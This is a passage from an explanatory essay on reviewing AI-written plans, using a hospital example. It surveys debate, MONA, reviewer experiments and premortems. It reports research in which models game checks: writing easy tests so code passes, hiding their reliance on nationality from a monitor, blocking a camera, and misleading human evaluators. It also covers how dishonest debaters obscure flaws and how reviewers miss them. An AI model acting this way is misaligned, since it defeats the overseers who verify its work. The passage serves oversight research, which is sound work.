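### Choosing which steps to read

Few reviewers have time to check every step, and the simplest way to choose which ones to check is random sampling. A reviewer who reads 50 of 500 steps has a 10% chance of reading a single bad step, and a lower chance of catching it if they might overlook the problem. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 25 of the 500 steps were bad, the same sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If the harm requires three particular steps, the chance that the sample includes all three is about 1 in 1,060.

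Reviewers can instead read the steps that look most dangerous, such as those marked irreversible. This is sensible, but it depends on the steps being marked correctly. Step 41 of the hospital plan, servicing a generator, looks reversible, so reviewers would probably skip it.

A third way is to have a second AI system, the opponent, search the plan and argue against it. Suppose a plan has eight main branches, each branch has eight smaller ones, and so on for four levels, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 steps. The opponent picks the weakest main branch, then the weakest branch inside it, and reaches a single step after four choices. The reviewer has looked at 32 short summaries, eight at each level. Doubling the depth to eight levels would raise the number of steps to almost 17 million, but the opponent could still reach any of them in eight choices. This assumes that the opponent can tell which branch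 is weakest.

### Debate as a search

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this kind of search into a method for training AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures, because the debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge can still treat the result as evidence about the whole tree, since each debater had every reason to pick its strongest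 reply.

The method is exact when the dispute is about a long calculation, such as a simulation of what a plan will do. For a calculation with 4,096 steps, one debater states the final result and the result after the first 2,048 steps. If the final result is wrong, there must be an error in one of the two halves, and the other debater says which. They keep halving the disputed part until one step is left, which takes 12 rounds, and the judge checks that step.

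Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE includes Bylander's planning problem, so in theory such a judge could even learn whether a plan exists. When the starting state is uncertain, the opponent can refute a plan in one move by naming a starting state from which it goes wrong.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The method also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment, and that the judge can trust any material a debater reveals. Irving and colleagues first tested debate on a task far simpler than auditing a plan. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's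 accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power and can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does far more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a plan, this would mean justifying every step in writing, whereas the original method could go straight to the step in dispute.

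### A flaw that neither side can locate

In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often give an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can locate the error. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published those numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and supports this with two statements: it has no factor below some number *X*, and it has none above *X*. At least one statement is false. The honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If the debate moves to one of the statements, the dishonest debater splits that range in two, and the honest debater again cannot choose.

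Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest argument about RSA-2048 looks different from the dishonest one. They were more worried about their physics questions. For every question they had been studying, they thought someone could build a dishonest argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was between near certainty and 96%. A judge would often have had to be 99% sure of a small point to pick the right side.

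In a plan of 4,096 steps, an opponent might be confident that something is wrong, perhaps because similar plans have gone badly, but not know which branch to choose. It would then have to guess among eight branches four times in a row, so each attempt would have a 1-in-4,096 chance of reaching the bad step. The reviewer would need about 2,840 attempts for an even chance of reaching it, which is no more practical than reading the whole plan. Barnes and Christiano similarly concluded that they would trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that one or two flaws would not overturn it.

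Reviewers could use one of their remedies for a different problem, vagueness. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the researchers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards. If step 158 of a plan reads "retire alarm systems that are no longer needed", a reviewer could ask several copies of the planner which alarms it means. If their answers differ, the planner either had not decided which alarms to retire or had left the step vague on purpose.

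### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by no longer asking the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one smaller claim to examine next and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover earns points only if it gets the direction right, and earns more the further off the estimate was. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's.

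Suppose a dishonest prover splits a plan into eight parts, one of which is unsafe, and neither it nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 1-in-8 chance of being the unsafe one. Whichever part the prover picks is probably safe, so the estimate was off by only an eighth. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about a sixty-fourth. The prover can't point to a badly wrong estimate, so it gets almost no reward. This is like a code reviewer who can't find the bug in a tangled program, asks for tests, and rejects the program if none come.

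The proof that honesty pays needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

for some modest number ρ. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

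A plan that is safe only if all its parts are safe is much less stable. With eight parts, each with a chance ε of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe can be as high as 8ε, so ρ is 8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is on the order of ρ to the power of the number of levels. With four levels, that is 8⁴, or 4,096 debates, which is no better than choosing branches at random. If the wards are instead safe as long as two of three backups keep running, at least two must fail together before anyone is in danger, which lowers ρ to 1.5. A plan built like that at every level would need about 5 debates. By this measure, plans with spare safeguards are much easier to audit than plans in which everything has to go right.

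The protection against a dishonest prover does not depend on stability. If an honest planner has only a delicate argument for its plan, the method rejects the plan because it cannot distinguish that argument from a false one of the same kind. It accepts these false alarms in exchange for safety, but it guarantees only the right incentives on average, not a correct verdict on each plan. It also assumes that the estimator can draw on the prover's own abilities, which would not hold if a weaker model were reviewing a stronger one. The estimator could also need a lot of computation. Eight claims can be true or false in 256 combinations, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with the cube of that number, nearly 17 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

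### Harm that is in no single part

So far the flaw has been in one step. Combined harm has no such step, so an opponent who looks for the hospital plan's weakest branch will find no branch that is weak. A group of *k* steps can be chosen from *n* in *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) ways. For 200 steps this gives 200 × 199 / 2 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 triples. If the steps are spread as evenly as possible over a dozen subgoals, nearly all of these groups cross from one subgoal to another:

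| Steps in the group | Groups in the plan | Groups inside one subgoal | Time to check all groups, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,900 | 1,568 (7.9%) | 332 hours |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 7,680 (0.6%) | 2.5 years without a break |
| 4 | 64,684,950 | 26,320 (0.04%) | 123 years without a break |

A team that gave each subgoal to a different reviewer, who examined every triple within it, would cover 0.6% of the triples. Checking all the pairs might not help either, because each pair of the hospital's three steps would pass if it left the staff some way to cope. The same arithmetic applies when a user splits a harmful request into several harmless ones.

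An opponent in a debate could still name the three steps and the week they share, but would first have to find the combination. A reviewer can make it easier to find by changing what the plan records.

Each part of the plan can come with a list of the shared resources it uses, removes or weakens, and on which days. With 15 resources, a plan of 200 steps needs at most 3,000 entries, whereas it contains 1.3 million possible sets of three steps. The effects are then added up in a running total. Suppose the ventilator ward starts with three safeguards: the generators, the alarm and access to patient records. Steps 41, 96 and 158 each remove one for the same week, so that week's total falls to zero. A rule that the total must never drop below two would stop the plan at the second loss.

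The forbidden combinations in the previous section had to be named in advance. A running total requires only a quantity worth protecting, and it catches any set of steps that uses up that quantity, including sets nobody thought of. The same method works for money spent, staff on duty, private data released or computer permissions granted. It will sometimes stop harmless plans, for instance when two safeguards are briefly out of use in calm weather. It also misses any resource that nobody listed. If the alarm and the generators share an unlisted fuse box, the totals may look fine even though one blown fuse would disable both.

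### Training a planner on approval of each step

An audit examines plans that already exist, whereas in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to stop a planner from learning harmful combinations. They study *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the model needs a combination of at least two steps to earn the high score. This is close to the definition of combined harm, except that training has rewarded the combination.

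Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for everything that follows from it:

value of a step = its own reward + expected later rewards.

A model can therefore learn to take a pointless-looking step now because it pays off ten steps later. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

value of a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval.

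The overseer, a person or a model, gives this approval by predicting how useful the step will be, without seeing the outcome. The planner can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible. This also reduces the selection against the reviewer described earlier, though a planner can still gain by making a single step look better than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. Two of the settings used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

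In the programming task, the model first wrote tests and then the code to be tested. An AI judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's score depended on passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but it did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the good tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

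In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model whose decisions still depended on nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and it did about as well as possible without using nationality. The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still left it out of its summaries while using it in its decisions.

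The third setting was a small grid in which a simple program pushed blocks into a hole in view of a camera. The program was supposed to push in one block, but it could score twice by first obstructing the camera. It was more likely to do this the further ahead its training let it plan. With MONA, it pushed in one block and stopped. When the overseer's judgement was poor, a program that looked only one step ahead did not do the task well, but one with a somewhat longer horizon did, still without obstructing the camera.

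Approval must not depend on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring the result, and the use of nationality returned. An overseer who simulates the plan and approves whatever scores well would face the same risk.

Whether MONA reduces performance depends on how performance is measured. In the programming task, it lowered the measured score but improved the work. In general, though, a planner trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that MONA could have produced a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes were still limited in scale.

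In the hospital example, MONA would remove any reward for arranging three harmless-looking steps to cause harm later. It would do much less to prevent accidental harm. If an overseer approved each step because it saved money, nothing in the training would teach the planner to avoid scheduling all three in the same week. MONA also does nothing to prevent harm within a single step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. The evidence so far comes from a toy grid and two-step tasks, not plans with hundreds of steps.

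### Putting many uncertain judgements together

An audit ends with someone combining the verdicts on the parts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this last stage can fail badly even when every verdict is sound. The paper examines a proposal to have AI agents research whether the next, stronger AI system is safe. The agents would produce many studies, and people or other agents would combine them into one estimate of the overall risk. The paper assumes that no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

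Some errors would be in the studies themselves, because much of this research calls for judgements people make unreliably, such as how far a result on a small test model applies to a powerful one. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

Other errors would come from dependence between the studies. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each give evidence that a new system is safe. The case looks very strong if the papers are independent, and much weaker if all ten share one doubtful assumption. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. The researchers add that a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair is independent, so comparing them in pairs may not reveal the problem.

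Suppose an audit finds that each of the hospital's three safeguards has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, all three happen together one week in a million. If the same storm causes all three failures, they happen together one week in a hundred. Assuming independence could therefore make the combined figure wrong by a factor of 10,000, even though each of the three reports is correct.

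Bowkis and colleagues think methods such as debate do not yet deal with this, because they mostly combine smaller claims by simple deduction. Some of the smaller claims will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true. Reading only the most important studies would reduce the number of connections to consider, but it would require trusting whoever picks them.

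The best replies come from two pieces written before the paper. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that a lot of safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it, but he thinks automated experiments could help a great deal there too. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike observes that AI systems have been taking over research work through many small improvements, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. He acknowledges that tasks needing research taste may become a bottleneck.

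Carlsmith's argument is strong for work that gets tested and corrected. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has corrected many errors this way, but reply that nobody can safely learn from a mistake that releases a dangerous system. Leike's argument has a similar limit, since gradual change helps only if the errors at one stage are found before the next. Most hospital plans meet that condition, because a bad laundry contract soon shows up in the accounts, but a catastrophic step does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing review methods on finished research projects whose results the AI system has not seen. Hospitals could do something similar with old plans, including some that ended in accidents.

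## Experiments with people who review plans

Every audit described above depends on a person recognising a weak step or a conflict between two steps. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments that show how often users, programmers and office workers do this when they check what an AI agent proposed or produced. The plans were short and the stakes were low, but the researchers usually knew where the flaws were, so they could count the ones people missed.

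### Editing a plan before it runs

The most direct test is in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each person worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a television repair or planning a trip to Japan. For each task, an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model, had written a plan of numbered steps. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, while the rest could not change the plan. The agent then carried out the plan in a simulation, and about half of each group could correct the agent's actions one at a time.

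The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. Editing improved one plan, made four worse and hardly changed the sixth. The plan that improved had put two currency exchanges into a single step, and the agent made only one of them because it turned each main step into one action. This plan failed every time without editing and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases with it. All three correct plans got worse, falling from a score of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8.

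Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. Screening plans by their answers would have caught 13% of the flawed plans and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance. People who could edit were hardly better at judging the flawed plans. They also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about planning.

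Some of this trust was reasonable. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still worked in more than 70% of runs when nobody edited it, because the agent made up for its faults. But the unedited currency plan never worked, and 80% to 89% of the people who saw it trusted it. Its flaw broke a formatting rule that participants had just learned from a tutorial, so experienced users might have caught it more often. He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they covered most of what the task required and were clearly organised, as the hospital plan would be.

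Correcting the agent while it worked helped more consistently. In the Japan task the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%. The mismatch was easier to see once the agent had proposed a particular itinerary.

### What helps people read a plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering a few questions would make people read more critically. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

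The questions about assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting poor work, without adding mental effort. Asking both sets gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' opinions of a method are a poor guide to whether it works. The result gives some support to starting a decomposition audit from each part's assumptions, although a writing plan has few of the connections that make the hospital plan dangerous.

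A clearer display may help less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used a web agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

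In the second study, people judged finished answers using different displays. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this is only a rough comparison. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's steps looked sensible. In the third study, an improved version of the list helped people find errors faster but did not make them noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who used the old display.

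Planning together with an agent may do more to prevent problematic actions than to help people recognise them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise web agents using four strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not equally improve people's success at stopping such an action once it was visible.

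### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they take actions that affect the outside world. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that can look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one case, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but several steps earlier it copied the raw invoice data into that file.

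Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. The researchers divided them among four displays, with 20 people using each:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
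| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with so few participants the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The statement made no difference in the cases most like the hospital plan, where the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either of the two fuller displays. These tasks had at most 12 steps.

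*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better at preventing overreach if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven.

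A second group used an AI filter that let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group approved those seven 46% of the time. They were no stricter than the first group, even though they should have refused most of the requests they saw. When software flags suspicious plans and a person makes the final decision, the person may therefore approve plans that the software correctly flagged.

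The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance the agent offered, and Yan recruited part of this group without random assignment. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a hospital that wants a firm limit on taking safeguards out of use would do better to write "never fewer than two".

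### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people followed an AI system's wrong suggestions even when they would have chosen better alone. Explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust the system more, because they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Making people think about why a suggestion might be wrong worked better, but they found it frustrating.

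The bias also appears in people who are actively checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 Python programmers six tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Although the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

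A manager therefore can't learn much by asking reviewers how sure they are. The time they spend is a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

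*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals, who had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions warned that the data did not record who had actually left. The agent usually invented a substitute measure from some of the data and then predicted it from the same data, which gave impressive but meaningless accuracy. Eleven of the 20 finished notebooks contained this error. People who left more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts questioned the agent more and finished less of the task. An organisation that rewards reviewers for the number of plans they clear will encourage them to question the agent less.

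### When harmful steps are rare

Participants in these experiments often saw bad work. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues broke the rules, as did 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study. Catastrophic steps should be far rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they rarely see, as they did in the visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues described earlier. Researchers have since found the same effect in people searching mammograms and skin images and in drivers looking for road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible.

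The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, during which people were told after each answer whether they were right, and then returning to rare targets without feedback. This also raised false alarms.

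Later studies have had some success with changing people's motivation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports a smaller prevalence effect when people earned rewards for finding targets, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from people's own interest in the task. Adding test cases with known targets is simpler, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it did not lead people to find more targets than having each image screened twice.

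It is uncertain how far these findings apply to reading plans. Part of the effect in quick laboratory searches comes from a habit of pressing the "nothing there" button, which matters less when each decision takes an hour. Other causes probably carry over. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Someone in the eighth hour of reviewing a 200-step plan is at least as likely to drift. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays in view until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals in older experiments on watchkeeping. Plan reviewers can also look again, but people still miss targets in scans, so this alone does not prevent misses. Reviewers may also have no idea what form the danger will take, which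 makes their search harder in that respect than a baggage screener's search for a gun.

A standard model of such decisions gives a sense of how large the drop could be. In this model, every request arouses some suspicion, harmful requests arouse more on average, and the reviewer refuses any request above a certain level. With the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones. This puts the two averages 1.77 standard deviations apart. Now suppose harmful requests become so rare that reviewers demand more evidence and refuse only 1% of the harmless ones. Their recall would be

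Φ(1.77 − 2.33) ≈ 29%,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart has not changed, yet they now catch 29% of harmful requests instead of 76%. The calculation treats 20 people as if they were one, and it ignores drifting attention, which would lower the figure further.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising agents fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task containing the error came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one flawless task came in between. These numbers are very small, and overall people fixed hidden errors about as often before a visible failure as after one. But the pattern fits the account of a participant in the researchers' earlier interviews, who described checking the AI's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well.

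### Training that makes errors convincing

The flaws discussed so far were ordinary mistakes or ones that researchers planted. A planner trained on people's approval may produce flaws that are harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested this on question answering and programming tasks. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to rate highly. The model learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when it was wrong.

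For comparison, the researchers trained a model that was rewarded only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. It was right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this training did not improve the model's explanations, so evaluators found them unconvincing and tended to answer "unsure". People could no longer reliably judge whether an answer was right by how convincing it was.

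This is an experimental example of the selection against reviewers described earlier. A hospital could measure its reviewers' recall on one model's plans, then see recall fall with a new model if developers trained that model on approval from similar reviewers. Reviewers also cannot rely on sensing that something is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite *Are You Sure?* (2026) for the finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them.

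### AI critics that help the reviewer

One response is to give reviewers a critic, an AI model trained to point out problems in another model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI describe one they built for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human critics in 63% of cases. The critic also found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It later found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

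The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to discard bad objections. That may be harder with a plan. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a bug is real, but nobody can safely test whether the generators, the alarm and the patient records would all be unavailable in a storm.

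The statement of combined effect in the study by Hossain and colleagues gives reviewers more limited help. The software records what the agent did and which files came from which, then describes what the next action would do, without evaluating it. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 95% of violations visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed its running record of earlier events, the detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 20%. This result supports keeping running totals for a plan, as suggested in the previous section.

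The volunteers saw only correct statements. In real use, the software would sometimes miss a violation, and a reviewer who had come to rely on it might not look further. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include statements that are deliberately wrong or incomplete, to see whether people notice.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which experts review long strategic plans that contain a planted catastrophic step, and the nearest studies differ in important ways. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compared two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one with planted flaws, and chose the sounder one. They knew that one design was flawed, and their job was to confirm that the flaws were fair tests for AI models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) concerns records of finished research.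 Ma and colleagues asked participants to improve a plan without AI help, but the plan was for a small data analysis.

The time required is probably one reason. If each review took ten hours, as in the hospital example, and one plan in 100 contained a catastrophic step, researchers would need 10,000 reviews, or 100,000 hours, to give reviewers 100 chances to catch one. That is more than 50 years of work for one full-time expert. Planting a catastrophic step in every second plan would cut this to 2,000 hours, but the reviewers would soon learn to expect one. Planting a few dangerous steps among the plans that reviewers have to read anyway would add much less work.

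## Red-teaming a plan before it is approved

Most people in those experiments read a plan and said whether it looked right. In *red-teaming a plan*, people or AI models instead work out how it could fail or do harm before anyone approves it. AI developers more often use "red-teaming" to mean sending a model inputs until it misbehaves. That kind of test shows how the model responds to hostile inputs, but the hospital's managers wouldn't learn from it that steps 41, 96 and 158 fall in the same week. To find that, somebody has to examine the plan itself for ways it could go wrong, which they can do without any access to the planner.

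### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a method for project teams. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. Writing alone lets people raise problems they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming rude.

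In one of Klein's cases, nobody mentioned time constraints during a project's 90-minute opening meeting. In the premortem, an executive suggested that the project had failed because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a company review. The manager then changed the schedule. Similarly, a hospital manager who hears that patients died during the week of the servicing has a reason to ask what else was out of use that week.

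The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people in that experiment who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein writes instead that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* claims a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which the experiment did not measure.

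Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who reviewed a university's response to a security breach. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group.

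Lowering reviewers' confidence helps only if it falls more for bad plans than for good ones. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so none of them could test this. A premortem may just make reviewers more likely to object to any plan, which would raise both recall and false alarms. One possible correction is adapted from a forecasting prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which asks a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast was too high, and then that it was too low. Plan reviewers could likewise imagine that the plan failed and explain how, then imagine that they rejected a plan that would have gone well and explain why.

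The most relevant experiment is by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), again as Collins describes it. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a historical project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that used a premortem identified more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and they found more risks that a panel rated both creative and plausible. However, there were only about 20 teams. Gallop also reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests, which suggests it did not do better in all of them.

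Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, but few teams simplified it. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 real premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the method, though the reviewers were practitioners judging their own practice. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about government strategy, warn that participants can use a premortem to weaken or delay a plan, and that its results may leak. They ran theirs quietly and kept no written record. A hospital would need a record, because without one nobody could check whether the revised plan addressed the listed failures.

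Open University Business School's *The pre-mortem mindset* recommends premortems for AI-written plans in particular, because such plans look polished even when their assumptions are weak. This is consistent with He and colleagues' findings on flawed plans that looked well organised. However, nobody seems to have tested premortems on AI-written plans with known flaws.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

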